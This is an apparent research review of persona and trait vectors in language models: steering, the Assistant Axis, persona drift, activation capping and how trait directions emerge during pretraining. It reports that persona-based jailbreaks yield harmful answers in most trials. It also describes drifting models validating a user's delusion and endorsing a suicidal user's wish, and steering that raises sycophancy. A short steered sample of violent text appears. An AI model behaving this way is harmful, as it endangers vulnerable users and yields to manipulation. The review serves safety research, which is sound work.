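The experiments used Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, adding each vector at several layers, multiplied by up to 2.5. A trait counts as *natural* if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. A *steerable* trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. An *intractable* trait starts below 70 and gains less than 10, or gives the pipeline no usable answers.

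| Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| 17 for a therapist | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable |
| 19 general | 3 natural, 16 steerable | 7 natural, 7 steerable, 4 intractable, plus evil |
| 8 for a primary-school teacher | 6 natural, 2 steerable | 7 natural, 1 steerable |
| 9 for an agent carrying out tasks | 9 natural | 9 natural |

The natural traits are mostly those that developers would want. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the therapist traits desirable. Six of these, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, compared with none of the ten undesirable traits. Steering produced the largest gains in exaggerated or unwelcome styles, raising hyperbole by 42 points in Qwen3-8B and 46 in gpt-oss-20b, and sycophancy by 33 in gpt-oss-20b.

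The categories are rough. A trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points, so a high baseline almost guarantees the label "natural". The gains are also averages over layers, which can hide a strong effect at one of them. In Feng and colleagues' layer test, for example, nervousness gained 32.5 points at layer 20 but only 10.5 on average, barely enough to count as steerable under this rule. (They used a lower steering strength, so the comparison is only illustrative.)

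Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test random vectors of the same length. Without that control, it is hard to know how much of the rise in hallucination, for example, is specific to the hallucination vector and how much would come from adding any vector of that length. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the models tested, though its scores for three traits in a third model followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's.

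gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so D⁺ was empty and the formula gave no vector. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tuned version that does write such answers. When they added it to the original model at layer 14, the average evil score reached 61.6. Scores varied widely between answers, with a standard deviation of 44. Some answers were still refusals, in which the model switched to refusing during its written reasoning.

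Failing to extract a vector is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the direction. The borrowed vector worked, which shows that the later layers of gpt-oss-20b can turn it into malicious text, but not that the original model ever produces the vector by itself.

### Adding and subtracting traits

For steering to change one trait at a time, the trait vectors should be orthogonal. Feng and colleagues treat their Big Five vectors as approximately orthogonal, except for opposite ends of the same dimension, such as outgoing and solitary, which point in strongly opposed directions. They also found exceptions between dimensions, such as nervous and careless, whose vectors have a positive cosine, perhaps because the two traits often occur together in text.

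The vector arithmetic was tested with a standard 44-item personality questionnaire, rewritten as scenarios so that a judge could score behaviour instead of self-description. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Adding the outgoing vector and subtracting the compassionate one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most traits, the score rose almost linearly with steering strength (correlations above 0.9).

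*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a theory of when sums of trait vectors should work. Under its assumptions, two traits can appear together if the cosine between their vectors is zero or positive and the second vector is strong enough. If the cosine is negative, at least one of the traits will not be expressed strongly enough, whatever the strength of the second vector.

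Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at 2.5 times their length. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In another 67, one stayed strong and the other lost more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, all of which combined two steerable traits, both lost more than 20 points.

The failures don't fit the theory well. The pairs that failed had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the pairs that worked. Angry and evil failed as a pair, although the two traits don't conflict. One possible reason is that the combined vector was too strong. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.24 add up to a vector 57 percent longer than either one, compared with 41 percent for vectors at right angles. Adding vectors may work for small changes but not for large ones.

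### The same trait in another persona

All of these vectors come from a chat model in or near its usual role as the assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, extracts trait vectors again while prompts make the model play other personas. The model's representation of a trait, such as assertiveness, varies with the persona, and the differences are consistent across traits and personas. They correspond to differences in how steering changes behaviour and in how well the vectors detect a trait.

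This is a serious problem for the claim that a trait has one direction. If the claim were true, extracting the vector under any persona should give the same direction, apart from noise. A weaker claim could still hold, in which each vector has a part that all personas share and a part specific to the persona p:

v(t, p) = u(t) + w(t, p)

Suppose the specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The vectors for two personas then have a cosine of 0.8 if the specific parts are half as long as the shared part, and 0.5 if they are equally long. In the second case, monitoring one persona with the other's vector would show only half the separation between answers with and without the trait.

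Monitoring can fail even if the direction stays the same, because a persona may shift all the activations. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the kind answers had an average projection of −1.0, and the midpoint between kind and cruel was 1.5. A persona that added (1.8, 2.4) to every activation would raise every projection by 3, which would move the average kind answer to 2.0, on the cruel side of the midpoint. A gruff but harmless character could therefore be flagged as cruel, and a shift in the opposite direction could let a cruel one go undetected.

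It is less clear that the trait itself has many representations. An assertive pirate and an assertive nurse use different words to do different things, and a difference of means includes those differences. Some of the variation could therefore come from how each persona expresses assertiveness. There is also evidence that personas share mechanisms. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, asked whether each persona has its own mechanism for preferences, and found a preference direction that personas largely share.

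Steering can't show that a vector is the only direction for a trait, because more than one vector can produce the same behaviour. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable. A vector that reliably makes the assistant malicious is one direction for malice in that setting, and there may be others.

Base and chat models are hard to compare because only the chat model defaults to the assistant persona, so the same pipeline could extract vectors from two different personas. The cosine similarity between those vectors might then be low even if post-training had created no new direction. A fair comparison has to use the same persona for both models, for instance by having each write lines for the same character.

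## Where does the assistant sit among the characters a model can play?

A persona vector represents one trait, but a character has many, so *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher, Michala, Fish and Lindsey, January 2026) studies whole characters. It compares the activations of chat models playing consultants, pirates and ghosts with those of the same models answering as themselves. The main experiments used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B (with its written reasoning switched off) and Llama 3.3 70B.

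### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues developed a list of 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, including an editor, a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each role has five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each one, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A typical question asks how the model views people who take credit for others' work. For the default assistant, the model answered the questions under four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

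GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the role answers into full performances, partial performances in which the model still called itself an AI, and answers with no role-play. The researchers discarded the answers with no role-play and averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the rest to get *role vectors*. A role could have two vectors, one for full and one for partial performances, if each group had at least ten answers.

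A model's role vectors together make up its *persona space*. To find its main dimensions, Lu and colleagues used *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components that hold 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
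| Second component | Informal to systematic | Collective to individual | Collective to individual |
| Traits closest to the default assistant | Calm, methodical | Pensive, educational | Strategic, patient |

These are few components for activations with thousands of dimensions, partly because averaging cancels out most differences in subject matter, as it does for persona vectors. Single answers vary in many more ways. In 18,777 answers from a public collection of chats, the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in activations, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax.

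The map also can't show whether persona space has the discrete regions that *Where is the Mind?* considers. It plots each role as one or two averages, which don't show whether the answers of a pirate and a smuggler form separate clusters or overlap.

### The assistant's place on the map

Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie at one end of the first component, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie at the other. The three models order the roles in nearly the same way. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly each role lines up with the component in each model, and the results correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. The models agree less on the later components. On the second, the correlation is 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but less than 0.61 between Gemma and either of them.

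If the roles on each component are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the default assistant lies 0.03 from one end of the first component, beside the reviewers and consultants. On each of the next nine components, it lies between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The PCA used only the role vectors, so the calculation did not force the assistant to an end of the first component.

But the partial performances may have made this result more likely. Gemma has 448 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 173 roles supplied both a full and a partial performance. Some of the variance on the map therefore comes from how far the model stopped presenting itself as an AI. A component that reflects this difference would have the assistant at one end.

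The choice of roles also matters. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, used the same 240 questions with 75 social roles, arranged in five steps from individuals, such as a worried parent, to global actors, such as the president of the World Bank. In Qwen3-32B, the first component explained 46 percent of the variance between these roles and was almost parallel to the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles (cosine 0.98). The default assistant was closest to the middle step.

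This is the same model, at the same depth, in which the assistant lay at the edge of the map of 275 roles. The two results are compatible, because PCA on a list of parents, administrators and bankers is unlikely to find a direction that separates ghosts from consultants. In two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues compared the direction for social scale with the direction that separates the assistant from the roles, and found cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35. The finding that characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant holds only for a particular list of characters.

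This pattern also doesn't hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, the first component did not clearly pick out assistant-like roles, and the default assistant did not lie at one end. The January abstract of *The Assistant Axis* described the assistant's direction as the leading component of persona space, but the ICML 2026 abstract omits that claim.

### Defining the Assistant Axis

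Since the first component can have different meanings in different models, Lu and colleagues define the assistant's direction by a contrast:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

The second mean includes only responses in which the model fully plays the character. The cosine similarity between this axis and the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models and above 0.60 at every layer. The two directions therefore overlap strongly, and steering along either has similar effects. They are not interchangeable, however, because limiting activations along the first component prevented fewer harmful answers than limiting them along the axis.

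This subtraction gives an Assistant Axis for any model and any list of roles, so the findings are about how stable the axis is and what it does, rather than whether it exists.

Using fewer roles and questions hardly changes the axis. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed it in Qwen3-32B from 30 of the 275 roles and 50 of the 240 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs.

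The axis changes a great deal with the language of the prompts. Yoo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol translate the prompts and questions into 30 other languages, and computed an axis for each. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743. Noise can explain only a little of the low Swahili figure. The axes from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886, and the corresponding figure for English is 0.969. If the two languages shared one true direction, their noisy estimates should still have a cosine of about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

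The less text a language has on the web, the less its axis resembles the English one (correlation 0.77) and the shorter it is (0.90). A short axis means the model's default answers and its role-play lie close together. This may be because the model is worse at acting in those languages. The judge counted 82 percent of role answers as full performances in the languages with the most web text, and 38 percent in those with the least. But the default answers alone show a similar trend, so poor acting can't be the whole explanation.

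Chinese is the exception. Its axis is the longest of all 31, but its cosine with the English axis is only 0.62, the lowest of any language with a lot of web text. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training on politically sensitive topics may have given the Chinese-speaking assistant a component of rule-following that the English-speaking one lacks. Testing this would require access to Qwen's training data.

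### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues steered the models along the axis and asked them who they were. They chose 50 roles near the assistant's end, such as lawyer and debugger, because an unsteered model usually accepts such a role while still calling itself an AI. Each role had four system prompts, and the questions included "What is your name?" and "Are you role-playing?"

Moderate steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on an assigned role completely. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life. Gemma tended to take on non-human identities, and Llama produced human and non-human ones about equally.

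Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical voice. When Gemma played a judge, it wrote that it was the gavel and the scale of justice. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the work that this voice may be what average role-playing looks like at its extreme. That makes sense because building the axis involves averaging hundreds of characters, which removes most of what is particular to a pirate or a nurse and leaves what their performances have in common.

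Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to *persona-based jailbreaks*, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character who would comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts led to harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the same kinds of question came without a character. With steering, the model usually still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly.

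Yoo and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a different persona-based jailbreak in nine languages other than English. Qwen3-32B gave clear harmful assistance in 51 percent of cases without steering, 23 percent with strong steering towards the assistant and 58 percent with steering away from it. When they steered away, a language's own axis raised the rate 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis. This gap is small given how much the axes can differ, so the part they share may produce most of the effect.

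### Drift in conversation

A model can also move along the axis without steering or a role prompt, which Lu and colleagues call *persona drift*. To study it, they had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play users in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Each simulated user had a backstory, a topic and a state of mind. One, for example, was a graduate student who kept freezing up over minor feedback from an advisor. The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each area and averaged the studied models' positions on the axis at each turn.

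The models stayed near the assistant's end in coding conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones, whichever model played the user. Philosophy moved Llama further than therapy did, and Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because the user wanted a particular literary voice.

In one longer conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen had been cautious at first, but by then it was telling the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama failed to recognise a distressed user's suicidal statements as an emergency and endorsed the wish behind them. In both cases, the model's position on the axis had fallen before it gave these responses.

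The relatively reassuring result for coding applies to short chats. *ContextEcho* (2026) compared 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding-agent sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in behaviour related to identity and style. Condensing the earlier part of the session to save space did not reliably reset the drift, but a single anchoring prompt largely restored the intended manner.

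Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message and less on where the model was before. This differs from the gradual slide that "drift" suggests, in which each step starts from the last. They converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and used regression to predict each answer's position and how far it had changed since the previous answer. The latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change.

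On this account, a model ends up far from the assistant because the messages it receives become more emotional or philosophical. But the small figure for the change is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. If every message in a conversation is about grief, the latest one predicts that the answer will be far from the assistant, but also that the previous answer was just as far away, so it predicts no change. A better test of whether drift builds on itself would be to add the previous position to the regression and see whether the prediction improves.

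One conversation supports the idea that a model can return quickly to the assistant persona. A prompt gave Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen's position in activation space returned to the assistant's range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

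### From position to harmful answers

Leaving the assistant's region is a problem mainly if the model then behaves badly. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 openings by combining each of the 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests in separate trials. The model's position after the opening correlated with its rate of harmful answers, with coefficients from 0.39 to 0.52 across the models.

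Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variance in harmful answers. Models near the assistant's end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more likely to comply. The axis therefore works better as a sign that a model has left its usual character than as a measure of how dangerous the new character is.

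*Activation capping* is a way to keep the model from leaving. It changes an activation h only when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. If the projection h·v is above τ, the minimum is zero and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ. In an invented example with v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (3, 1) and τ = 4, the projection is 2.6, so the formula adds 1.4v. The result is (3.84, 2.12), which has a projection of exactly 4.

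Despite its name, this operation sets a minimum. By the definitions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the method, the formula above is a *floor*, which raises projections below a threshold, rather than a *cap*, which lowers projections above it.

Lu and colleagues tried several thresholds and ranges of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections in the models' earlier answers, which is close to the average projection of a default answer. The best layers were 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. With these settings, harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent (Anthropic's summary says roughly 50 percent). Scores on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. In reruns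 of the two troubling conversations, Qwen gave appropriately cautious answers to the claims about its consciousness, and Llama identified the user's distress.

This is a good result for such a simple change, but a 60 percent reduction from rates of 65 to 88 percent would still leave harmful answers in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The researchers also chose the settings based on these same tests, so the effect could be smaller on new ones.

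Anthropic's claim that capping leaves most behaviour untouched may be true only in English. Yoo and colleagues projected Qwen3-32B's average default answers in 31 languages onto the English axis, and only the English average was above the English threshold. Using that threshold, capping would push the model even during ordinary answers in Spanish or Hindi, and hardest in the languages with the least web text.

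### Being the assistant, or not playing a part

Because the axis is the difference between default answers and role-play, an activation can be far along it either because the model is showing more of the assistant's traits or because it just isn't performing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default assistant has 1 unit of assistant-like traits and 0 of theatricality, while the average role has 0.7 and 1. Subtracting the role from the assistant gives (0.3, −1). This axis would mostly measure whether the model is playing a part, since its cosine is 0.96 with the absence of theatricality and 0.29 with the assistant-like traits.

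In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found something like this pattern in a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model's default answers with stories it wrote and with its answers as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They then steered with each latent that passed their filters to see what that latent did.

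The model kept many of the assistant's traits when it role-played other characters. Latents for the assistant's typical habits, such as offering help, were active in 82 percent of default answers on average and in 57 percent of role-played ones. A latent that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 percent of answers from the assistant and from all four characters, including the dog. But with one exception, the latents for the assistant's traits and identity were active in no more than 2.2 percent of stories.

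Role-play mainly added a state that Danilov and colleagues call *Immersive Simulation Mode*. They found two latents especially closely linked to it. One was active in 4.3 percent of default answers, 45 percent of the teacher's answers and at least 97.5 percent of those from the other three characters. Strengthening this latent made the writing more literary, while weakening it made a character sound like the assistant again, often with the assistant's usual introduction.

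Danilov and colleagues also built their own version of the Assistant Axis from default answers and these four characters. Strengthening the immersion latents moved the model towards role-play on this axis, and weakening them moved it towards the assistant. So, at least in this model, a position near the assistant end partly reflects a lack of immersion. The evidence comes from only four characters and 50-token answers, although the researchers confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B.

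Immersion could also explain the order of the roles on the larger map. The teacher is the least immersed of the four characters and the most similar in style to the assistant. Tutors and consultants lie near the assistant on the map, while bards and ghosts, which call for much more acting, lie far away.

It may also account for some of the drift. The same latent was active in 23 percent of Gemma's default answers to users who expressed stress, and in 16 percent of its answers to users who expressed anger. Some of these answers had a theatrical tone or contained stage directions, although nobody had asked for a performance. Gemma entered this state immediately, whereas Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns. A model that drifts in a therapy-like conversation may therefore be starting to act out a scene with the user.

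The jailbreak results can't show which interpretation of the axis is right. Persona-based jailbreaks work through role-play, so anything that stops a model from playing a character should weaken them, even if it makes the model no more helpful or honest. It would be more informative to steer the model along the axis and test it on jailbreaks that involve no character.

Another way to separate the two readings is to compare the assistant with something other than role-play. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) used ordinary dialogues to compute a direction for the user's side of the conversation. Most assistant traits pointed away from this direction, most strongly "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", though the cosines were modest. This suggests that the assistant's character has some content beyond the absence of acting. But which traits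 stand out depends on the comparison. "Patient" pointed towards the user here, while in Llama 3.3 70B it was among the traits closest to the default assistant.

The difference between the two readings matters when the same axis appears in a base model. A network can learn to distinguish theatrical speech from plain advice by training on plays, novels and professional manuals, so a base model could have much of this axis without having anything like a finished assistant.

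## Do these directions exist before post-training?

A base model can already continue sermons, consultants' reports and villains' speeches. If it represents those voices with the same directions as the chat model trained from it, the chat model had much less to learn in post-training. Researchers can check this by comparing the two models' activations on the same text, or by steering one model with a direction taken from the other.

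### A base model reads the assistant's answers

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues repeated their mapping of characters on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They gave it the role-play answers that the chat version had written, recorded its activations and ran the same analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model, and the default assistant again lay at one end of the first component.

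These are close matches. Even at 0.83, each direction accounts for 69 percent of the other's squared length. Lu and colleagues also found a cosine above 0.99 between the two models' vectors for every role, but that may be weaker evidence. They don't say whether they first subtracted the average of all the roles, and role vectors have much in common because they all come from fluent answers to the same questions. Suppose each vector has a shared part of length 10 and, at right angles to it, a role-specific part of length 1. If the shared part were the same in both models but the role-specific parts were unrelated, the cosine would still be 100/101, or 0.99. The components are better evidence because the analysis subtracts the average before computing them.

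A more serious limitation is that the base model only read these answers. This makes no difference for the chat model, because a transformer computes the same activations for a text whether it is writing or reading it. But the base model might never have written these answers. The result shows that its activations already distinguish a bard's answer from an analyst's in much the same way as the chat model's do, but not what the base model would write by itself.

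The comparison could also miss a direction that post-training added. PCA finds the directions along which the roles differ most, so a new direction would change the first three components only if the roles differed a lot along it.

### The chat model's axis in base models

Lu and colleagues also took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", which call for a self-description but leave open who is speaking. The researchers generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into broad categories.

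Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers in supportive, professional roles, such as therapists and consultants. In both models, it produced significantly fewer speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Other changes depended on the model. Gemma's speakers were less often outgoing or anxious, and Llama's were less often creative or curious.

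The axis has a matching effect in a base model, which is evidence that post-training did not create it from nothing. The effect also suggests that the axis measures more than a lack of acting. A lack of acting could explain why there were fewer spiritual speakers, but it doesn't as easily explain why the speakers became kinder.

Still, steering made the base models write as helpful people, which they could do without representing an AI assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. Marks and colleagues make the stronger claim that the same axis exists in the base models, and they count this as direct evidence that post-training selects a region of an existing persona space.

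The steering result can't establish that the base and chat models have the same axis, because only part of the chat model's axis may have existed before post-training. For example, the axis could be 0.8 units of an old direction for helpful people plus 0.6 units of a new direction at right angles to it. Adding this axis to the base model would still make the text more helpful, at 80 percent of the strength of the old direction alone. The experiment would look successful even though 36 percent of the vector's squared length was new.

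The idea of an artificial speaker may also partly predate post-training. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, which found that latents for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, and for computer-controlled characters in video games, are often active when the model talks to a user. The model could have learned about such machines from stories and articles before post-training.

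### Four traits through pretraining

The Assistant Axis experiments used finished base models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour while a base model was still learning. They used 17 of the published *checkpoints*, or saved copies, of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion tokens into pretraining to about 6.1 trillion.

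The usual pipeline uses a system prompt to instruct a chat model to be evil. A base model isn't trained to follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced them with descriptions of a character called Alex, who is either malicious or kind. They also turned the questions into unfinished sentences, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", for the model to continue. Each continuation was at most 64 tokens long. They then filtered the continuations for trait and coherence and computed the difference of means, as is done for chat models.

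Activations change a great deal in length over pretraining, so adding the same vector could be a strong push at one checkpoint and a weak one at another. To correct for this, the researchers steered with

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the average length of the activations in the model they are steering. The constant c then gives the length of the push as a fraction of a typical activation. In the base checkpoints, c was 0.5 for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness and 0.3 for humour, so these were large interventions.

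After 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, the model couldn't write coherently enough for the method to extract a vector for any trait. After 8.4 billion, it could write coherent text about Alex but could not yet portray him as evil. By 12.6 billion, within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, the method produced vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness. Adding them to the same checkpoint raised the trait scores by 10 to 17 points out of 100.

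The model's text was still crude at the 21-billion-token checkpoint. In one example, asked to continue a sentence about Alex dealing with business competitors, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. When steered with the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them, then described him going through the world of the living, killing and maiming.

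Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether any push this large would make a half-trained model write something disturbing. They used two kinds of control vector, both the same length as the real ones: random vectors, and vectors computed from the same answers after randomly swapping the labels for "trait" and "opposite". The controls had effects near zero on average, while the real vectors had three to ten times as much effect. This makes the early vectors hard to dismiss as side effects of disturbing the network. The audit of 53 traits in chat models lacked a control of this kind.

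The early results are noisy. Seven checkpoints trained on fewer than 100 billion tokens gave a vector, and steering had a statistically significant effect at six of them for evil but only three for sycophancy. The effect on humour was weak throughout, with a gain of only 5 points at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour requires an understanding of language use that the model was still developing, whereas evil is common online and simpler to express.

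The 0.22 percent figure is an upper limit on when these representations first appear, because the method requires a model that can write. A checkpoint that can't write a malicious sentence might still respond differently when it reads one. Giving every checkpoint the same finished answers to read, as Lu and colleagues did with Gemma, could therefore reveal directions at earlier checkpoints.

### Old vectors in the finished chat model

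Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with vectors from the base checkpoints. They conclude that vectors from early pretraining remain effective after post-training, but the individual results are weaker than this suggests. The table gives the change in trait score, in points out of 100.

| Trait | Earliest vector, in its own checkpoint | Earliest vector, in the chat model | Final base vector, in the base model | Final base vector, in the chat model | Chat model's own vector |
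|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +9.7 | +0.1 | +16.5 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophantic | +12.1 | +4.7 | +16.2 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impolite | +16.9 | +0.8 | +38.1 | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +1.2 | +0.2 | +5.3 | +1.2 | +8.6 |

The earliest evil vector worked in the checkpoint it came from, but it changed the chat model's score by only a tenth of a point. That effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but too small to matter in practice. No impoliteness vector had a significant effect on the chat model until almost 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. Of the four traits, only sycophancy had an earliest vector with a useful effect on the chat model.

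The chat model responded to trait vectors from its base model, but much more strongly to those from the end of pretraining than to earlier ones. The final evil vector had 58 percent of the effect of the chat model's own evil vector, and the final sycophancy vector had 35 percent. The ratio for impoliteness is less meaningful because the two tests used different layers and strengths.

The replication on Apertus-8B, another open model with published checkpoints, suggests that the early vectors lose much of their effect before post-training, because the useful direction moves during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used vectors from early Apertus checkpoints to steer the final base model. Evil vectors from checkpoints in the first 2.1 trillion tokens added between 2 and 7 points, compared with 14 for the final vector at the same strength.

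In other respects, Apertus broadly supports the OLMo results. Vectors for evil and impoliteness already worked at its first available checkpoint, but that checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of pretraining, which is too late to confirm the earlier emergence seen in OLMo. In the Apertus chat model, vectors from the final base model raised sycophancy by about 30 points and impoliteness by 29, but evil by less than 5. In OLMo's chat model, the evil vector was the strongest of the four. Some of this difference may be due to weaker steering for evil in Apertus, but it is still a reason not to generalise from one model's post-training.

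### When are two directions the same?

In OLMo, the earliest trait vectors have a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones. This is far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, as calculated earlier, but it is only a 9 percent overlap in squared length. The early and final vectors are therefore related, but it would be generous to call them the same direction.

Random vectors are also a weak baseline. All these vectors come from short passages about Alex, and the evil and impoliteness vectors followed roughly parallel paths through pretraining. If the early evil vector were just as close to the final impoliteness vector, the 0.3 would be little evidence of anything specific to evil.

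A concept's vector can also drift during training without the concept disappearing. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In Pythia-160M, the directions of most latents turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000 of 143,000. They then rotated gradually, and their final directions were still noticeably similar to those just after the turn. Most latents persisted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints.

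A crosscoder can follow a rotating direction because it gives each latent one activation strength for all the checkpoints. A latent counts as the same if it responds to the same text, even if its direction has changed. By that standard, an early and a late evil vector could represent the same thing despite a cosine similarity of 0.3. One could test this by running the same new passages through both checkpoints, projecting each checkpoint's activations onto its own vector, and checking whether the two sets of projections rank the passages in the same order.

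The content of the trait also changed somewhat during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil continuations into four kinds described by the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in OLMo's pretraining and also increased in Apertus. A difference of means therefore compares an early idea of evil with a later one, and it also reflects how well each checkpoint writes.

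Even at a single checkpoint, the extracted vector depends heavily on the kind of text used. For the final OLMo base model, the researchers extracted evil vectors from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from stories. The cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5. Each vector could still increase evil in the other kinds of text, though the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not significant. In dialogues, the story vector added 25.5 points, more than the 18.8 added by the dialogue vector.

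If changing only the kind of text brings the cosine below 0.5, then a cosine of 0.3 across almost all of pretraining is less of a break than it first appears. The same result also shows that successful steering is weak evidence that two directions are the same. For a small push, adding αv has an effect of roughly α(v·r), where r is the direction to which the rest of the network responds, so any vector with a positive dot product with r will steer the model. A vector with a cosine of 0.5 with r has half the effect of r at the same length, and doubling its length gives the full effect.

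For large pushes, a vector's cosine similarity with the final vector was a poor guide to its effect on the chat model. If the effect were proportional to the cosine, the earliest OLMo vectors would have about 30 percent of the final vectors' effect, or 3.4 points for evil and 2.1 for sycophancy. The actual effects were 0.1 and 4.7 points.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues report cosine similarities between base vectors. They do not report them between base and chat vectors, the comparison most directly relevant to post-training. Their claim that post-training inherits the directions, rather than overwriting and rebuilding them, is supported only by steering results.

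If a vector from the base model works in the chat model, the chat model can still use a direction that existed before post-training, but it could also have a new direction for the same trait. Testing whether the chat model's direction is new requires adding it to the base model, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. Doing the same with the evil and sycophancy vectors, and comparing the results with those from the base model's own vectors at the same strength, would be a much better test of whether post-training creates these directions.

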